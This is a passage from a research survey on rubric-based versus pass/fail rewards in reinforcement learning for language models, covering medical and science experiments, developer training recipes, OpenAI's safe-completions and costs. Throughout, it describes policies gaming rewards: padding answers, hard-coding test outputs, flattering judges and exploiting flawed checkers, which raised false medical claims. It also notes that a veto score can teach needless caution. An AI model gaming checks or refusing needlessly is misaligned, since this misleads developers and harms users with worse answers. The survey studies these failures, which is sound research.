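The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with half the criteria hidden, the only setting they ran twice. The second run scored 23.1, about the same as with no criteria hidden. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing.

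Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16 points from its peak in science. That peak was 69.8, compared with 67.5 without dropout, so stopping either run near step 200 would have produced a much better model than continuing with dropout. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

Randomly hiding criteria works less well when several of them check the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than hiding criteria individually, though in the repeated medical setting it scored higher in only one of the two pairs of runs. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group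 of answers scored 1.2 points lower than using no remedy.

### Training from a rubric without a judge

A policy can't exploit a judge that plays no part in its training. Mahmoud and colleagues noticed that the untrained model, when it could read the rubric, scored 0.75 in medicine by the panel's standard, about twice what any trained policy achieved without reading it. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, turned this into a training method. The policy writes one answer without the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model, which can see the rubric, reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces

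loss = average over tokens of the distance between the policy's probabilities and the frozen copy's

This gives the policy guidance on every token.

Across four models, the new method raised rubric scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The new method needed no calls to a judge, while GRPO needed about a million in medicine alone. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO matched the new method in medicine and scored higher in science (39.2 versus 35.9).

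The difference in false statements was larger. The researchers had a model list and check the medical claims in each answer by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Claims per answer | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| Rubric, no judge | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 45.1% |

That is about 5 false claims per answer before training, 9 after training without a judge and 17 after GRPO. Removing the judge therefore avoided much of the increase, but the policy still learned from a rubric that rewards inclusion, and its answers became less accurate. The results also depend on how the method is run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a similar method with shorter generated answers, and HealthBench scores fell from 26.1 to 25.1 for one model and from 31.4 to 27.0 for a larger one.

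### How policies hack pass/fail rewards

Policies also exploit pass/fail rewards, usually by satisfying the check without doing the intended task. If a test suite runs a program on ten known inputs, a program can pass by storing the ten expected outputs. When Li, Su and colleagues gave full reward for any code that compiled, their agent did not get better at repairing code. The programs that printed a constant, by contrast, exploited partial credit.

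In mathematics, a correct final answer can hide a similar problem. In a 2025 experiment by Mang and colleagues, a model trained with a binary reward scored 31 points higher on AIME when judged by its final answers than when its reasoning also had to be valid. A checker with a flaw that the model can learn can do far more harm. In 2026 work by Egashira and colleagues, training with the "python" checker cut accuracy to below 1%.

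These rates and the 65% from the medical audit measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of reward is easier to exploit. The 65% is a share of newly earned credit, the 31 points are a share of problems, and the flaw in the "python" checker was deliberate. Mang and colleagues used both kinds of reward on the same problems, and their rubric reward narrowed the gap to 21 points. But those problems had known answers, which medical advice lacks.

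There is stronger evidence that the two rewards lead to different kinds of hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues describe the difference as gaming explicit rules versus exploiting a judge's preference for flattery, self-praise or length. Under a pass/fail reward, a trick gets full reward if it passes the whole check and none otherwise. A weighted sum rewards each small trick separately, so the policy can learn them one at a time from the start of training, and no single answer has to look like cheating.

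When a task allows both rubric and pass/fail checks, each can catch some of what the other misses. StitchCUDA, a system by Chen and colleagues, combines rubric rewards with rewards for code that runs correctly, so superficially meeting the rubric earns no reward by itself. Medical advice has no such second check. Developers can detect a program written only to pass the tests by running new ones, which takes little effort. To detect an answer written only to satisfy the rubric, they need graders who don't share the judge's leniency and who notice what the rubric omits. In the medical audit, even frontier models preferred the worse-rated answers when given the rubric.

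## What developers report using

Developers who publish their training recipes mostly use both kinds of reward. They use pass/fail rewards for mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, and have a judge score the rest, often against a rubric. Their reports are good evidence that rubrics are used at large scale, but rarely show whether the rubrics made the models better, because a released model differs from its predecessor in many ways at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have the strongest models, publish much less about their rewards.

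### Openly released models

Reports from three developers describe this split: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and *GLM-5* (2026) from the Chinese company Zhipu. A blog post, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), describes a similar split in a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company.

| Model | Tasks with a checkable result | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rule-based checkers and test cases | Rubrics, with the policy as its own judge |
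| Nemotron 3 Super | Verifiable rewards, with a separate stage for software engineering | A final stage of training on human feedback |
| GLM-5 | Binary rewards from a judge or test system chosen for each field | Rules, learned reward models and language-model judges combined |
| Kimi K2 | Pass/fail | The policy compares pairs of its own answers, using rubrics |

DeepSeek has come to use learned graders more. It avoided them for R1-Zero and used them only briefly for R1. By December 2025, it was using a language-model judge with a separate rubric for each prompt to train DeepSeek-V3.2 on general tasks, though it still used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For V4, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models trained on human feedback and had the policy grade rollouts against rubrics itself. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to answer and to judge, so its grading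 should improve along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations.

A model that grades its own output may overlook the same faults it missed while writing. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" but gives no comparison with a separate judge alongside the claim. That comparison would be useful, because switching to a stronger judge in the medical audit greatly reduced what the policy could exploit.

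DeepSeek also no longer mixes all the rewards in one final run. It trains a separate specialist for each field, using that field's own prompts and rewards, then trains a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on its own answers. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) traces this method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and says Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. The method may help with the conflict Huang and colleagues found, where training on creativity and empathy made a model worse at following instructions. But if a specialist has learned to pad its answers to please a judge, the final model will presumably copy the padding.

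NVIDIA's practice changed within a year. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all task types at once was more stable than training in stages, and less prone to reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* kept a large mixed stage but moved software engineering out of it, because its rollouts take much longer to generate, and put human feedback last. Nemotron 3 Ultra then switched to specialist models. For general conversation, NVIDIA has relied on a judge trained on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes also training that judge with reinforcement learning, and cites earlier findings that such judges generalize better than ordinary preference models.

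### Pass/fail rewards on hard problems

Zhipu used binary rewards to train GLM-5 on hard problems, where the case for partial credit should be strongest. It chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that a stronger model, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. It sampled 32 rollouts per problem. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 32 rollouts receive the same reward in 72% of cases. Zhipu nevertheless reports stable and significant gains in mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. Some of the binary rewards came from judge models rather than programs that checked the answer.

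For general tasks, Zhipu requires correctness before it considers empathy or task-specific quality, because a polished answer with factual errors can mislead the user. It combines scores from rules, learned reward models and language-model judges because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover little, and learned reward models give steadier scores than language-model judges but are easier to exploit. Zhipu also added answers written by human experts as examples of style, after seeing that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic answers. The medical experiments produced verbose answers too.

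A developer can also avoid tied groups by choosing easier problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, using a reward taken largely from DeepSeekMath-V2 but without the credit for accurate self-assessment. The training set held 9,597 problems that, according to a DeepSeek judge, the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. At a success rate of 25%, a pass/fail reward would give every attempt the same score in only about 1% of groups of 16. Selecting problems this way therefore supplies much of the training signal that partial credit would otherwise have to provide.

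### Earlier recipes from 2025

Moonshot used its policy as its own judge about a year before DeepSeek-V4 did. For requests such as creative writing, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers using rubrics. To discourage reward hacking, some criteria penalized answers that opened with praise for the user or explained why the answer was good. Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with verifiable results so that its standards would not depend only on its own preferences. Moonshot trained its later models on a wider range of tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to text and images together, and *Kimi K3* (2026) applied it to general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, though K3's abstract does not describe how Moonshot scored them.

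Alibaba and the research institute Ai2 used similar mixtures of rewards in 2025. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on general tasks using rules, a judge that compared answers with a reference, and a preference model. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 using checkers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a judge's score between 0 and 1 for chat.

### What the recipes leave untested

None of this shows how the models would have turned out with a different reward. Mistral's test of the pass-rate reward and Meta's AdvancedIF experiment are rare cases where a developer trained the same model under different scoring rules and published the results.

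*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that developers' reports also can't show how much any single dataset contributed, because developers usually train on many together. The study trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on each of five sets of tasks that experts had built for the data company Surge AI. The sets cover software engineering, complicated constraints, long sequences of tool use, charts and business documents. Each run started from the same model and had no supervised stage.

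Training on the software tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%, which cut failures by about 40%. The gain reflects the combined effect of the expert-built tasks and the extra training. Measuring how much the scoring rule contributed would require training on the same tasks with a different rule.

### OpenAI's advice on graders

OpenAI has given customers more explicit advice on partial credit than it has published about its own training. In 2025 it offered reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that trained an OpenAI model using a customer's prompts and grader. The grader could be an exact-match test, a measure of text similarity, a short Python program, a language model that returned a score, or a formula combining several of these.

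OpenAI's documentation advised customers to produce a smooth score instead of a pass/fail result, because a score that rises gradually shows the training algorithm which changes help. It recommended using a language model as a judge when code could not do the grading, and warned customers to guard against shortcuts that earn high scores without real skill.

The advice is sound for a customer whose model almost never succeeds. It is less convincing for a model that already succeeds fairly often, because a smooth score can still rank answers wrongly, as the share of tests passed did in the experiments on code. The documentation gave general guidance without experiments, so it is weak evidence against results like these.

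### Safe-completions

In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, OpenAI described a reward that gives partial credit for answers to risky requests. Its earlier safety training had mostly taught models to decide whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly when the wording of a request reveals little about the user's intent. For example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb.

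The new method, called safe-completions, grades the answer and not the request. For each answer, the reward is

R = h × s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining why the model won't give the details and suggesting a safer route to the user's goal.

Suppose a full set of ignition instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general safety advice with a pointer to the manufacturer's documentation scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging them would give the dangerous instructions 0.5, nearly as much as the refusal's 0.55. Multiplying prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious safety failure, while an answer that is only partly unsafe loses only part of its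 reward.

Because helpfulness is multiplied by the safety score s, a small gain in helpfulness raises the reward in proportion to s, so extra detail adds almost nothing to the reward for an unsafe answer. Bundled criteria have the same property. As with any veto, if the judge wrongly gives a harmless answer a safety score of 0, the answer loses all its credit, and the policy could learn to be needlessly cautious on the topics where this happens.

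OpenAI reported that safe-completions made models safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the answers more helpful. It compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, although the two models differ in many other ways, and also ran a more controlled experiment. That experiment changed both the reward and the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning, so it supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores.

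### A deployed search engine

Yuanbao, an AI search engine from the Chinese company Tencent, uses rubrics to choose the documents a language model reads before it answers. *From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rubrics are made. For each training query, ChatGPT, Claude and GLM each search the web and write an answer, and a prompted model extracts candidate criteria from the answers. A model then makes the criteria more specific by reading the top 15 documents from the existing search system. For example, it might replace "performance" with a particular speed increase over the previous generation of a product, and the system checks that figure against search results. The finished rubric assigns weights to what the documents must contain as a group and deductions to faults they must avoid.

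The search runs in three stages. A retrieval model finds about 1,000 documents, a ranking model cuts them to about 20, and a selection model picks between 3 and 8. The retrieval and ranking models learn from labels of 0 to 3 that reflect how well each document meets the rubric. Only the selection model trains by reinforcement learning on the rubric score. It makes eight selections per query, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges them. Selections that score above the group's average become more likely, as in ordinary GRPO. For the others, the model learns to imitate the group's best selection instead of just making the poor ones less likely.

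Tencent ran the new system on 5% of its traffic for 14 days, and annotators blindly compared its answers with the old system's on 1,000 queries. The reported 8.52% improvement in answer quality is the share of comparisons the new system won minus the share it lost, or about 85 more wins than losses. This is good evidence that users got better answers, and it comes from people who had not seen a rubric score.

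It is much harder to tell how much the rubrics contributed, because several components changed at once. Tested separately, the new selection model gained 4.82%, the ranking model 3.94% and the retrieval model 0.40%. Even these tests combine several changes. For example, the old ranking model learned from users' clicks, while the new one learned from the rubric-based labels and also had extra training objectives, a different loss function and a further round of training on human annotations.

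For the selection model, reinforcement learning seems to have added little. The old model's selections averaged 9.45 for usefulness on the rubric-based scale. Imitating a stronger model's selections raised the average to 9.70, while ordinary GRPO reached 9.68 and the full method 9.73. The rubrics may have helped more by producing good labels and examples than by supplying a reward. Lu and colleagues did not train a version with a pass/fail reward.

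They did test the rubrics themselves, by measuring how often the judge and a human annotator preferred the same set in 2,000 pairs of document sets.

| Judge's instructions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No detail from the top 15 documents | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

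The weights made almost no difference, which is consistent with the training experiments where new weights didn't help. Removing the negative criteria eliminated more than half of the rubric's benefit. This is a concern in fields such as medicine, where the audited rubrics put about 90% of their weight on what a response includes.

Some search tasks have a known answer, which allows a different combination of rewards. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues train search agents with a rubric that breaks a complicated question into separate facts. An agent gets credit for a fact only if the pages it cites support the fact and the fact is part of a chain leading to the answer. Only attempts with the right final answer can earn this extra credit, so the rubric separates sound research from lucky guesses without rewarding well-cited wrong answers. The method beat a pass/fail reward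 on four benchmarks, but it adds no signal on questions that every attempt gets wrong.

### What rubrics cost at this scale

A large developer can afford to judge every rollout against a rubric if the judge is cheap. Lambert cites Beam, an October 2026 model from Reflection AI, whose reinforcement learning took more than 100 million rollouts and about 7.1 million GPU-hours. Ten verdicts per rollout would come to a billion verdicts. At 2025 prices for the judges in ProfBench, these would cost about $200,000 with gpt-oss-120b, $3 million with GPT-4.1 and $12 million with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The training itself would cost $14 million even at $2 per GPU-hour. Using the policy as the judge, as DeepSeek does, avoids paying another company but still takes computing time.

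Expert labour is harder to price because developers and their suppliers seldom publish contracts. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training tasks, paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At $85 an hour, 10,000 rubrics that each took an expert one hour to write would cost $850,000, before any review or the supplier's margin. Difficult work may take longer. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues took 45 minutes per comparison, without having to write the criteria.

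Tencent's selection model alone was trained on 180,000 queries. Writing a rubric for each by hand, at an hour per rubric, would take one person about 90 years of full-time work. Tencent wrote only a seed set by hand and had language models generate the rest. Zhipu used paid experts more narrowly, working with outside annotation companies to develop mathematics and science questions. Once one of these questions has a reliable answer, further attempts at it need only be marked pass or fail.
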